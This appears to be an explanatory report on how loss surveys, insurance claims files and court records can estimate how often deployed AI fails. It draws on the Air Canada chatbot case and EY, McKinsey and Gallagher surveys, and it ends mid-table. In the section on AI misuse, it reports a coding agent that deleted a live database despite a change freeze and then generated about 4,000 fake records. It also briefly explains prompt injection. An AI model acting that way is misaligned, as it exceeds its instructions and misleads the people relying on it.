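# Loss surveys, insurance claims and court records as evidence of how often deployed AI fails

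## How does an AI error become a recorded loss?

When a deployed AI system makes a mistake that costs someone money, the company may report the loss in a survey, an insurer may open a claims file, a vendor may pay a refund, or a court may hear a case. Researchers, insurers and regulators use these four kinds of record as evidence of how often deployed AI fails. Developers usually measure reliability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, but the scores are a poor guide to how a system will handle customers' own problems. Loss records do come from real use, but because they record only losses, they miss the many errors that never cost anyone enough money to be reported.

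According to *AI Risk*, an article on the German insurer Allianz's website, AI rose from tenth place in 2025 to second in 2026 in the company's ranking of business risks, but would not rank among the most significant causes of loss in today's claims data. Either AI seldom fails in practice, or most of its failures never become recorded losses.

### One wrong answer and its traces

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, as stated on a web page linked in the chatbot's answer. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and did not get it. These events are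 public because British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, described them in its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

The wrong answer was recorded in several places, most of them private. Moffatt kept a screenshot and exchanged emails with the airline. In one email, on 8 February 2023, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. Fifteen months after the error, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

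An insurer probably never heard of the Air Canada case, since a large company normally pays such a small sum itself. If a pollster had asked an Air Canada manager in 2023 whether AI had cost the business money, the answer would have depended on whether that manager knew about one email exchange. The decision also does not record how many other passengers received the same answer from the chatbot. If the chatbot gave it to everyone who asked, this one court record may represent anywhere from one error to hundreds.

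Even the cause of the error is uncertain, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it ran. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls the episode a hallucination, the usual word for false content that a language model generates and presents as fact. That may be right, but the tribunal's decision would read the same if an employee had typed an outdated rule into a scripted menu.

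### Failures, losses and claims

A *failure* occurs each time a deployed AI system gives a wrong output or takes an action it should not have taken, whether or not this harms anyone. The chatbot's answer would have been a failure even if Moffatt had ignored it. The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by a stated amount of use, such as tasks, conversations or miles. A *loss* is money or other value that a firm or a third party loses because of an event. A *claim* is a demand for payment, which a harmed party may make against a firm or a firm may make to its insurer.

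*Exposure* is the amount of use, or the number of insured firms and years, over which losses could have arisen. It is the denominator of a rate. Insurers also use the word loosely. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from the association of US insurance regulators, defines it as "risk of possible loss". To calculate rates, actuaries need something they can count. Milliman's *A beginner's guide to the casualty actuarial language* (2022) lists the customary choices, including revenue for general liability and the number of vehicles or miles for motor liability. It also explains that a doubling of a fleet's losses in a year is less alarming if the number of vehicles has doubled too.

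The customary measures, revenue and company size, work badly for AI. Trout and colleagues point out that these measures cannot distinguish a firm that occasionally runs an internal tool for summarising documents from one whose autonomous agents answer customers across all its product lines. They would prefer insurers to measure AI use directly, for instance by counting the calls a firm's software makes to a model. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the market for such insurance, but the objection to using revenue holds regardless.

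Insurers divide claims experience into *frequency*, the number of claims per unit of exposure, and *severity*, the average cost of each claim. Their product is the expected cost of claims per unit of exposure. An insurer can use this figure to set a price without knowing how often the insured system errs, which is one reason claims files contain so little about errors. Claim frequency can be thousands of times smaller than the system's failure rate.

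The losses an insurer sees also depend on the *retention*, often called a deductible, which is the part of a loss that the insured firm bears itself. Milliman distinguishes two kinds. Under a deductible in the strict sense, the insurer pays the whole loss and then recovers the firm's part, so the insurer's records include small claims. Under a self-insured retention, the firm handles the claim and notifies the insurer only as the cost nears the retention amount. Two firms with identical chatbots and complaints can therefore have quite different claims histories.

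### A system that errs and a system that someone misuses

Published totals of "AI losses" often mix AI failures with losses in which the AI worked as its users intended. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after a deepfake video call tricked an employee in Hong Kong. The software that produced the fake faces did what its users wanted. The AI did fail in a case that Trout and colleagues cite, where a coding agent from the software company Replit was told to freeze all changes but deleted a live database, then generated about 4,000 fake records.

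Allianz Commercial, the Allianz business that insures companies, published a report in November 2026 with a finer division. As Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, summarises it, the report distinguishes four kinds of loss:

- In a direct AI loss, the system's own mistake, decision or output does the harm. The example is a truck crash whose victim alleges that a driver-assistance system failed to detect a vehicle in its blind spot.
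- An AI-related loss arises from governance, legal or third-party issues around AI, as when shareholders sue a company for "AI washing", or overstating what its AI can do.
- In an AI-accelerated loss, criminals use AI to enlarge a fraud or an attack.
- In an AI-dependency loss, something else breaks and reliance on AI makes the damage worse. A cyber-related outage hit a retailer's supply chain platform, on which its AI forecasting and warehouse tools ran; the distribution centres fell back on paper and picked the wrong products.

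Only direct losses belong in the numerator of a failure rate. The retailer's wrong picks are excluded because they came from the paper process that replaced the AI. The FBI's figure of $893 million for AI-related cybercrime against Americans in 2025, which Hinton also reports, measures losses to crime and has almost no bearing on how often a company's own chatbot misleads its customers. The International AI Safety Report 2026 draws a similar distinction. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes it as one between malicious use, where someone intends harm, and malfunctions, where a system fails or operates outside its intended parameters.

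Attacks are hard to separate from AI failures when the attacker works through the victim's own AI. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its owner's. Because there is a culprit, an insurer may well file the event as crime or cyber. But the agent also took an action it should not have taken, so the event is a failure under the definition above. Two careful analysts could count the same event differently, and it isn't obvious that either would be wrong.

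### The policies that might pay

No traditional kind of business insurance is specifically about AI. Four kinds matter most for AI losses, and the glossary by Trout and colleagues gives close to standard definitions of them.

Commercial general liability insurance covers claims by outsiders for bodily injury, property damage and certain other personal injuries that arise from a firm's operations or products. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance or, in Britain, professional indemnity insurance, covers harm that a firm's mistaken work or advice causes its clients. An accountant whose AI tool miscalculates a client's tax would claim on this policy first. Cyber insurance pays for losses from data breaches, ransomware and network outages, including cleanup costs. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders, and often the company itself,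 against allegations of mismanagement or misleading disclosure, so they claim on it when sued over AI washing.

Which policy applies depends on the kind of harm, and the same model can cause several kinds. If a language model gives a client bad advice, the loss probably falls under professional liability insurance. If it leaks the client's data, cyber insurance is more likely to apply. The deleted database is different because the firm damaged its own property, and there may be no claim from anyone outside it. General liability insurance covers claims by others, so it would be of little use.

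Many of these policies neither name AI nor exclude it, so their general wording may cover an AI loss. Insurers call this *silent cover*. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of the AI-agent risk on insurers' books fell under silent cover. An insurer that pays such a claim files it under the policy that covered it, and AI's role may go unrecorded. A growing number of policies now exclude AI losses, and a firm with such a policy has little reason to report one to its insurer.

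### The chain as a product

It is possible to write the whole path from use to claim as one multiplication:

recorded claims = uses × failure rate × share causing harm × share noticed × share traced to AI × share pursued × share insured and above the retention

Each share is a fraction of the failures that remain after the previous link. For example, the share noticed is the fraction of *harmful* failures that somebody notices.

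The reasons an AI error never becomes a recorded loss are mostly mundane. Many wrong answers do no harm because the user ignores them or checks elsewhere. Harmful ones can go unnoticed. Trout and colleagues describe agent failures as "often silent", since an agent that goes wrong may keep running and produce plausible output where older software would have crashed. A firm that notices the damage may still not connect it with AI, especially if, as Hinton reports, employees use public AI tools without approval. Pursuing a claim takes patience, and Moffatt took over a year to recover C$650.88. Even then, an insurer pays only if the policy covers the loss and the cost exceeds the retention.

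The following numbers are invented, purely to show the arithmetic for a customer-service chatbot.

| Link | Invented value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 conversations | 1,000,000 conversations |
| Failure rate | 2% | 20,000 failures |
| Share causing harm | 5% | 1,000 harmful failures |
| Share noticed | 30% | 300 |
| Share traced to AI | 50% | 150 |
| Share pursued | 10% | 15 |
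| Share insured and above the retention | 20% | 3 claims |

Twenty thousand failures lead to three claims, even though none of the five invented shares is extreme. Multiplying the five shares gives the *reporting share*, the fraction of failures that reach a given record. Here it is 0.015%, or about one failure in 6,700.

An outsider who wants the failure rate has to run this calculation backwards. She sees three claims and may learn, with luck, that there were a million conversations. Dividing the claims by the conversations, and then by each of the five shares, gives a failure rate of 2% if the shares are right. If each share could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the same three claims are consistent with any rate from about 0.06% to 64%. The low figure, about one conversation in 1,600, applies if all five shares are really twice as large as she assumed, which makes the overall reporting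 share 32 times larger (two multiplied by itself five times). The high figure applies if all five are half as large.

Reaching those outer limits requires all five errors to go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. Treating each factor of two as a typical error and combining the five in the usual way on a logarithmic scale gives a factor of two to the power √5, about 4.7 in each direction, and a range from roughly 0.4% to 9.4%. But independence is hard to defend, because a firm that keeps poor logs will notice fewer failures and also trace fewer of them to AI. Measuring two of the five shares exactly would shrink even the outer limits to 0.25% and 16%.

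Chance also adds uncertainty, because three claims is a small number. A count of three is consistent with an average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 claims, using the standard 95% interval for rare events. Even if the shares were known exactly, this would leave the failure rate between about 0.4% and 6%.

The formula also makes two simplifications. First, it treats each share as a single number, although costly failures are far more likely than cheap ones to be noticed, taken up by a lawyer and paid for by an insurer. The average claim is therefore a poor guide to the cost of the average failure. Second, it assumes that each failure leads to at most one claim. Insurance policies often contain aggregation clauses, which combine related errors into a single loss, and Trout and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether many similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as one loss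 or many.

Trends in recorded incidents have the same ambiguity as levels. Trout and colleagues built an index of publicly visible incidents involving advanced AI from news reports, lawsuits and AI companies' own moderation figures, and compared it with an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They cautiously interpret this as a sign of growing reliability. But incidents per use equal the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are reported, so a fall in either would produce the same curve. They suspect that the news-based part of their index increasingly undercounts incidents, because individual mishaps become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The moderation figures also include harms that the companies prevented, which makes the trend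 harder to interpret. They write that it is unknown how often AI fails inside businesses.

### Four records, four missing denominators

Insurance claims are recorded at the last step of this process. Other records draw on earlier steps, so in principle they can include more failures. In the invented example, a manager with perfect knowledge could report in a survey the 150 harmful failures that people noticed and traced to AI. Refunds and court cases would come from the 15 that somebody pursued.

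| Record | Who reports | What the count covers | Missing denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loss survey | A manager at the firm that uses the AI | Firms that say AI cost them money, or their estimates of how much | Number of AI tasks behind each answer |
| Insurer's claims file | The insured firm or the person it harmed; the insurer's staff classify the claim | Demands for payment under a policy | AI use by all the insured firms, including those without claims |
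| Refunds and credits | The vendor or the firm that dealt with the customer | Payments to customers who complained | Conversations or tasks, including errors that drew no complaint |
| Court record | The person who sues; the court that publishes a decision | Disputes that someone filed or a judge decided | AI uses, and the disputes that ended privately |

The rows overlap. Milliman notes that a claims listing sometimes includes "incident only" entries, for events that the insured firm or its insurer knows about although nobody has filed a claim, so a diligent insurer's file can also cover earlier stages of the chain. Surveys vary even more, and some contain no losses. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market in London, polled its members in mid-2025 because the market had no claims data on AI. It asked which scenarios concerned them most,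 among them AI that gives a client wrong advice, and how large the losses might be. The answers record what insurance professionals expected. A survey that asks companies what AI has already cost them gives more direct evidence of failures, though it still relies on a manager who noticed the damage, connected it with AI and is willing to report it.

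## What do company loss surveys measure?

In mid-2025 the accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 975 executives in 21 countries, all with some responsibility for AI and all at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. EY (2025) reported that 99% of the companies had lost money through "AI-related risks" and that 64% had lost more than $1 million. It put the average loss among affected companies at $4.4 million. EY's longer article on the survey, *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, gives a total of $4.3 billion for the whole sample.

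EY counted much more than a system getting something wrong as an AI-related risk, so these losses don't show that nearly every large company has had an AI failure that cost it money.

### What counted as a loss

The risks that companies most often said had harmed them were non-compliance with AI regulations (57%), damage to sustainability goals (55%) and bias in outputs (53%). Only biased output is clearly a failure of the system. A company can break an AI regulation by neglecting its paperwork, even if its system makes no errors. In a release on the 100 British respondents, EY (2025) explains that the sustainability item refers to high energy use, and accurate models use energy too.

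EY's national releases name other risks from the same survey. The table sorts the main ones by whether they could arise without any failure.

| Risk | Share reporting it | Could it arise without a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliance with AI regulations | 57% | Yes, for example through missing documentation |
| Harm to sustainability goals | 55% | Yes, because working systems use energy |
| Bias in outputs | 53% | No |
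| Inaccurate or poor-quality training data | 53% (Britain) | Yes, if staff find and fix the data before use |
| Hallucinations or misinformation | 63% (Singapore) | No |
| Legal liability | 63% (Singapore) | Yes, for example in a dispute over copyright |

The $4.4 million average loss covers all the risks together, so wrong outputs could account for most of it or very little.

It is also unclear whether every respondent was describing something that had happened. EY's *Why responsible AI is critical for trust and bottom-line performance*, written for Irish readers, presents the Irish answers on similar risks as "concerns", with 63% of respondents citing the lack of explainability in AI decisions and 49% citing energy use. That wording may be a loose paraphrase, but an executive who is worried about a risk could easily give the same answer as one whose company has paid for it.

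The national samples are also small, which makes their percentages imprecise. EY (2025) reported that all 30 Singapore companies surveyed had lost money and that 63% of them, or 19 companies, had lost more than $1 million. Even if EY had picked the 30 at random, the share of comparable Singapore companies with losses that large could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

### Almost everyone said yes

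A yes-or-no question is most informative when the answers divide evenly. Here roughly 965 executives said yes and ten said no. A bank whose chatbot gave one wrong reply and a retailer whose pricing software failed every week would both have said yes, so researchers cannot use the answer to rank the two companies or their systems. The ten "no" answers are also hard to interpret, because a few people in any online survey misread a question or click carelessly.

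Large companies would tend to say yes when asked whether AI has caused them any loss, even if their AI were very reliable. Suppose each use of AI has a small probability *p* of causing a loss. A company with *n* independent uses then has at least one loss with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a million uses a year, this probability is 99% if *p* is about one in 217,000. If *p* were one in 1,000, each use would be over 200 times as likely to cause a loss, but the share of these companies saying yes could rise by only one percentage point.

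The $1 million threshold separates companies better, but it is the same for companies of every size. For the smallest company in EY's sample, $1 million is about 0.1% of annual revenue. A company fifty times larger, with fifty times as much AI use, could exceed the threshold even if it lost much less per task. EY does not adjust its results for this difference in exposure.

### Other surveys, other answers

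At about the same time, the consulting firm McKinsey asked a narrower question in *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). It surveyed people at all levels of seniority, 1,753 of whom worked for organisations that regularly used AI. Of these, 51% said their organisation had experienced at least one negative consequence from AI in the past year, and 30% reported a consequence of inaccuracy, the most common problem. McKinsey's question comes closer to measuring failures, although a negative consequence need not cost money.

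A second McKinsey survey, from December 2025 and January 2026, produced a far lower figure. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations, and its respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment decisions. About 8% reported AI-related incidents, much the same as a year earlier.

In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, according to Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) describes this as a loss or claims "due to AI-related risks". The polling company Opinium conducted the survey in November and December 2025, and Gallagher (2026) gives the sample as 1,250 business leaders.

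| Survey | What respondents reported | Who answered | Recall period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, mid-2025 | Financial losses from AI-related risks | 975 executives at companies with over $1 billion in revenue | None in EY's release; the trade press gives the past year | 99% |
| Singla and colleagues, June–July 2025 | At least one negative consequence of AI | 1,753 people at organisations using AI | Past year | 51%; 30% for inaccuracy |
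| Business Insurance on Gallagher, November–December 2025 | A client's AI-related loss | Insurance professionals | Past year | About 20% |
| McKinsey, December 2025–January 2026 | AI-related incidents | Specialists at about 500 organisations | Not given in the article's text | About 8% |

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Firms Lose Average of £2.9m to AI Risk* is the trade-press source for the recall period in EY's survey. The period matters because a company reporting losses from five years of AI use has had more time to lose money than one reporting on twelve months. EY's own article says companies had "already suffered" losses, a phrase that could cover losses from before the recall period.

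Company size could explain much of the gap between EY's 99% and McKinsey's 51%. Every company in EY's sample had over $1 billion in revenue, compared with 38% of McKinsey's full sample. If harmful events are random and equally likely per use, a 51% chance of at least one event corresponds to an average of 0.7 events a year, and a 99% chance corresponds to an average of 4.6. A company's chance would therefore rise from 51% to 99% if it used AI six and a half times as much, even if its AI were no less reliable. The gap probably reflects both company size and EY's broader list of risks.

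Wording seems to matter more in explaining the gap between McKinsey's two surveys. People in governance jobs may reserve the word "incident" for an event that sets off a formal response, and McKinsey also asked those who had experienced incidents to judge how their organisation responded. An employee who spends an afternoon correcting a false figure in a slide might call the lost time a negative consequence but not an incident. Even the 30% figure for consequences of inaccuracy must leave out most errors. If we again assume that events are random, 30% corresponds to about one event a year for every three organisations, which is implausibly few if the events are wrong answers from AI in regular use.

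Gallagher's one-in-five figure has a different denominator. It is a share of insurance professionals, each of whom may know many clients. If each professional knew the full loss history of 50 separate clients, and losses occurred at random among clients, a 20% share knowing of at least one loss would imply that about 0.4% of clients had one. With ten clients each, the implied share would be 2.2%. Neither number estimates the true rate, because professionals hear about only some losses and two of them may hear about the same one.

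In May 2026 Gallagher restated the result as "one in five businesses" having had losses or made claims. That is up to fifty times as high as the figures just calculated from the original question. In the same article John Farley, who leads the broker's cyber liability business, said, "We don't have enough losses to see a market shift yet". His remark is hard to reconcile with losses at one in five businesses, unless most of those losses were small or uninsured.

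McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for its next annual report. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks that organisations were trying to reduce but gives no new figure for negative consequences, so it cannot extend the earlier trend. Of those surveyed, 552 had also answered the previous year's survey. Their answers about negative consequences would have shown whether the same people were seeing more problems, without the usual worry that a new sample contains different kinds of company.

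### How a few answers can set the average

Research on cybercrime surveys offers the closest precedent for these problems. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined estimates of losses from phishing and identity theft. They divide a survey's total error into three parts:

total error = sampling error + non-response error + response error

Sampling error arises because the people researchers contact differ from the population. Non-response error arises because the people who reply differ from those who do not. Response error is the gap between what respondents say and the truth.

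**Non-response.** Executives whose companies have lost money may be more willing to answer a survey about AI risk, or less willing if the subject embarrasses them. Florêncio and Herley show that when victims are rare, the estimated share of victims is roughly the true share multiplied by the ratio of victims' response rate to non-victims'. If victims are five times as likely to reply, the estimate is about five times the true share. The methodology note in EY's release gives no response rate.

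Non-response is a poor explanation for EY's 99%, however. If affected companies are more likely to answer, this multiplies the *odds* that a respondent is affected, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. If affected companies were five times as likely to answer, the true odds would still be about 20 to 1, or 95%. They would have to be about 95 times as likely to answer to turn a true share of 51% into 99%. The breadth of EY's question is a much more plausible cause. The bias could matter a great deal for Gallagher's survey, where a fivefold difference in willingness to answer could turn a true 5% into about 20%.

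This paragraph is from memory and has not been verified. Companies' accounts rarely have a line for AI losses, so an executive has to decide which costs count and then estimate them. When Singla and colleagues asked how AI had affected organisations' costs, 24% of respondents did not know, which is some evidence of how hard this is. Another 7% said that AI had made costs worse. A company can lose money on one AI project and still save overall, so these results do not contradict EY's, but they leave unclear how nearly all of EY's executives could report a loss.

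Florêncio and Herley describe similar guesswork among victims of identity theft. In a 2006 survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, the median victim thought the thief had obtained $500 but reported no personal loss. Some published totals apparently used what victims believed the thief had gained. Florêncio and Herley also warn that vague categories encourage people to include experiences the survey isn't about. One respondent to the commission's identity theft survey claimed $999,999 for "theft of intellectual property".

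A quantity has a heavy-tailed distribution when a few very large values make up much of the total. Household wealth is the usual example, and AI losses are probably distributed the same way. Air Canada paid Jake Moffatt C$812.02 over its chatbot's wrong answer, whereas some companies in EY's survey reported losses of more than $10 million.

Florêncio and Herley use a Pareto distribution, a standard model for such quantities, in which the top fraction *P* of the population holds this share of the total:

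*W* = *P*^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer the parameter α is to 2, the more concentrated the distribution. For US wealth α is about 2.32, so the top 1% hold 33% of the wealth and the top 5% hold 48%. If AI losses were equally concentrated, about ten of the 975 executives EY surveyed would report a third of the total losses. EY gives an average loss of $3.9 million for its 100 British respondents, and at the same concentration five of them would report nearly half of the British total.

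Errors in such data do not cancel out, because a reported loss cannot fall below zero but can be exaggerated without limit. Suppose EY's respondents had typed in dollar amounts, and one executive whose company lost $5 million entered $500 million by mistake. The total would rise from about $4.29 billion to $4.79 billion, and the average from $4.4 million to $4.9 million. If the executive had mistakenly entered zero instead, the total would fall by only 0.1%. The median would barely change in either case.

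The Federal Trade Commission discarded two answers from its survey of about 5,000 people that would have added $37.3 billion to its national estimate, roughly tripling it. A few answers can have this much effect when researchers scale a small sample up to a whole country. If 1,000 respondents represent 200 million people, each dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the estimate. EY did not scale up its $4.3 billion figure, which covers only the companies in its survey.

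EY may also have prevented a single enormous answer from distorting its average, if respondents chose ranges such as "$1 million to $10 million" instead of entering amounts. EY's release does not explain how the firm calculated the average, but the published results divide companies at $1 million and $10 million, and EY calls the average "conservatively estimated". Both suggest that respondents chose ranges. To calculate an average from ranges, an analyst has to assign a dollar value to each one, and the top range has no midpoint to use because it has no upper limit.

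The next table shows how much that choice can matter. It applies EY's published shares to 100 companies: one with no loss, 35 with losses up to $1 million and 64 with larger losses. The split of those 64 is invented, with 49 losing between $1 million and $10 million and 15 losing more.

| Value assigned to each range | 35 companies | 49 companies | 15 companies | Average loss of the 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
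| Bottom of the range | $0 | $1 million | $10 million | $2.0 million |
| Midpoint, but $10 million for the top range | $0.5 million | $5.5 million | $10 million | $4.4 million |
| Midpoint, but $30 million for the top range | $0.5 million | $5.5 million | $30 million | $7.4 million |

The same answers yield averages from $2.0 million to $7.4 million. The middle row matches EY's figure, but other divisions and values would too, so the match does not show that EY used this method. Ranges limit how much a mistaken answer can change the average. The executive who meant $5 million could at worst have ticked the top range, adding about $4.5 million to a $4.29 billion total under the middle row's method. But if a company had actually lost $500 million, the same method would record $10 million.

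Florêncio and Herley advise readers to disregard loss estimates published without a median or some other measure of concentration. EY's results allow a partial check. Since 64% of companies lost more than $1 million, the median loss must be above $1 million, so the average is less than 4.4 times the median. In one set of cybercrime complaints that Florêncio and Herley discuss, the average was $5,580, almost ten times the median of $575. This suggests that the use of an average is a smaller problem in EY's survey than the definition of a loss.

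### Does governance reduce losses?

In its article, EY uses the survey to argue that companies lose less when they govern AI well. Companies with a clear set of principles for responsible AI had experienced 30% fewer risks than companies without one. Companies that had lost more than $10 million had, on average, 4.5 out of ten "correct controls" (safeguards suited to particular AI risks) in place, compared with 6.4 at companies that had lost $1 million or less.

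The survey cannot establish this claim, mainly because the same executive described both a company's governance and its losses. An executive who is proud of the AI programme may overrate its safeguards and forget its mishaps. The claim is still plausible, because a company that checks its AI's output should catch some errors before they cost money.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose principles make no difference to risk. Half of all executives are pleased with their AI programme. Of these, 80% say they have clear principles, and on average they recall being harmed by three of the risks on the list. The other half are dissatisfied. Only 20% of them say they have clear principles, and they recall five risks on average. The executives who say they have clear principles then report an average of 3.4 risks, and the rest report 4.6. That is a difference of 26%,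 close to EY's result.

The other benefits that EY reports point towards a general effect of this kind. Companies that monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report cost savings. EY also links monitoring and oversight committees to employee satisfaction. A public commitment to responsible AI may reassure anxious staff and win customers' loyalty, as EY suggests, but companies with good management or optimistic executives would tend to do better on all these measures anyway.

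Differences in exposure could also produce the pattern for large losses. A company that uses AI in every department has more opportunities to lose $10 million than one with a single pilot project, and may find it harder to put controls everywhere. EY's comparison does not separate such companies. But monitoring should uncover losses that would otherwise go unnoticed, and Singla and colleagues found that organisations were more likely to be tackling risks that had already harmed them. Both would make well-governed companies report more problems, so the real benefit of governance could be larger than EY's comparison implies.

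McKinsey's data do show the opposite pattern in one group. Singla and colleagues identified 109 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with a substantial part of their organisation's earnings. These respondents were trying to reduce more risks than others but were also more likely to report negative consequences, particularly over intellectual property and regulation. Their organisations had deployed twice as many AI applications, so they may well have had fewer problems per application. A fair comparison would need losses per task, which neither survey reports.

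EY relied on executives' answers to judge which controls their companies had. When it asked the same executives to match suitable controls to five AI risks, only 12% got all five right. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%. These results weaken the survey's evidence on controls.

A better test would compare companies' logged errors before and after they introduced a control, using similar companies that had not yet introduced it as a comparison group. It would also have to record how much the companies used AI, since a new control may lead a company to use AI less.

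### Who benefits from the figures

EY sells help with the problems that its survey describes. In June 2025, four months before it published these results, it announced a set of risk management products called EY.ai for Risk, developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Its article on the survey recommends that companies adopt a comprehensive approach to responsible AI and train their executives. A high loss figure makes that advice more persuasive, and a broad definition of risk raises the figure. EY chose the survey's questions and headlines, but nothing suggests that it invented any answers, and it discloses more about its sample than many sponsors do.

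The other sponsors also have interests, though not always in larger losses. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and its 2025 report notes that the survey's ten leading practices match all six parts of the firm's own method for transforming businesses. Gallagher earns money from arranging insurance and advising on risk, and its infographic on the survey (Gallagher, 2026) ends by inviting readers to get in touch. The infographic also warns that how insurance policies define "loss" will be pivotal, and the definition matters just as much in surveys.

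Later accounts often state the findings more strongly. EY's global release describes governance as "linked to" better business outcomes, but its British release has the headline "Responsible AI governance boosts business performance". CIO Dive, a trade publication, wrote that governance offers companies "a buffer against risks". Reuters' *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) referred to nearly every large company that had introduced AI, although EY had results for 975. It also gave their combined losses as $4.4 billion instead of $4.3 billion.

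### What the surveys can still show

Comparisons within one survey are more reliable than its totals. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the same people considered the same list of problems, so a general tendency to exaggerate would affect all the items to some extent. Inaccuracy ranked first, which is decent evidence that companies notice wrong outputs more often than, say, harm to physical safety. The ranking does not show that inaccuracy costs them the most money.

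Surveys can also capture costs that never lead to an insurance claim, such as staff time spent correcting errors. The 30% who reported consequences of inaccuracy therefore provide some evidence of how many organisations that use AI have noticed failures, but the figure cannot be converted into a failure rate.

Survey questions about past events are better than questions about expectations. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. A year later, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported a reduction. Forecasts of AI losses could be wrong by as much, in either direction.

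Sponsors could make their surveys much more useful by asking how many tasks the company's AI handled, how many errors staff found, how many of those errors cost money, and how much the largest one cost. They could also publish the median loss beside the average and report losses from wrong outputs separately from energy and compliance costs. Many executives would have to answer "don't know" when asked about errors. The share who did would be worth publishing, because it would show how many companies can't notice most of their AI's failures.

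## What do insurers' claims files show?

An insurer's claims file should be better evidence than a survey answer, because the firm must document its loss and the insurer has a financial reason to check. So far, insurers have confirmed few losses in these files as AI losses. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *Reported AI losses understate the true risk* (2026), which reproduces a press release on Allianz Commercial's November 2026 report, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers based on current claims data.

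AI may seldom cause losses large enough to claim for. Claims may also be late, or insurers may be paying them without recording that AI was involved, and all three could be true at once.

### What a claims file holds

When a firm reports a loss, the insurer opens a file and assigns it to a claims handler, who investigates, decides whether the policy applies and negotiates any payment. The file usually holds the dates of the event and the report, a written account of what happened, the payments so far and a *reserve* (the insurer's estimate of what it still has to pay).

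The handler also chooses codes from fixed lists. One code gives the line of business, such as cyber or professional liability, and another gives the cause, such as ransomware or negligent advice. Analysts mostly count codes and seldom read the written accounts. If an accountant's AI tool miscalculates a client's tax, the handler will probably code the claim as negligent advice, because that is what the client alleges. The payment may be the same whether the mistake came from a model, a spreadsheet or a trainee.

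Hinton reports from Allianz's study that most insurers are not yet set up to track claims caused by AI. Allianz is building a system to record AI as a cause of loss in every line of business. A list of loss scenarios from the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) suggests that the system needs to be that broad. The list puts wrong AI advice to clients under professional liability, but it puts a fall in share price after a company's own managers rely on a wrong AI analysis under directors' and officers' insurance.

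Insurers can easily count the claims in a category once it has its own code. Allianz Commercial analysed almost 8,000 business interruption claims from five years, worth almost €7 billion. It expected about 700 cyber claims for 2025, according to African Eye Report's *Cyber Insureds Gain Momentum Against Attackers, but Supply Chain Challenges Remain* (2025). Neither Allianz's July 2026 article on AI nor its November press release includes a count of AI claims.

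### What insurers have seen so far

Allianz Commercial is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros. Its examples are accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. According to the press release, these cases could cost the insurance industry around $100 million in total, but Hinton writes that each could cost that much. Only the vehicle accidents could count as AI failures.

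A cause of loss also has to produce large total payouts to reach the top 20. Business interruption cost Allianz Commercial about €1.4 billion a year on the figures above, so the company could receive dozens of modest AI claims a year without AI coming near the top of its list.

Each year EPIC Law Firm Group, part of an insurance broker, surveys insurers that sell professional liability cover to lawyers. *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reports that seven of the 13 insurers surveyed said AI-related claims had increased over the past year. In earlier surveys, underwriters were worried about AI but had not seen any claims.

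The reported result gives the direction of change but not the number of claims. An insurer that went from no claims to one saw an increase, so the seven insurers could have as few as seven claims between them. The share of legal professionals using generative AI for work also rose from 31% to 69% in a year, according to an industry report that Snape cites. With more than twice as many users, claims should rise even if the tools make errors at the same rate as before.

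Where insurers have no claims to count, they have asked underwriters for their opinions. The Lloyd's Market Association survey listed 65 loss scenarios and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. The association analysed the four scenarios with the most answers, scored each for plausibility and potential loss, and multiplied the two scores to get the overall impact.

| Scenario | Plausibility (out of 5) | Size of loss (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
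|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives a client wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.8 | 10.72 |
| An AI malfunction stops a firm's systems | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
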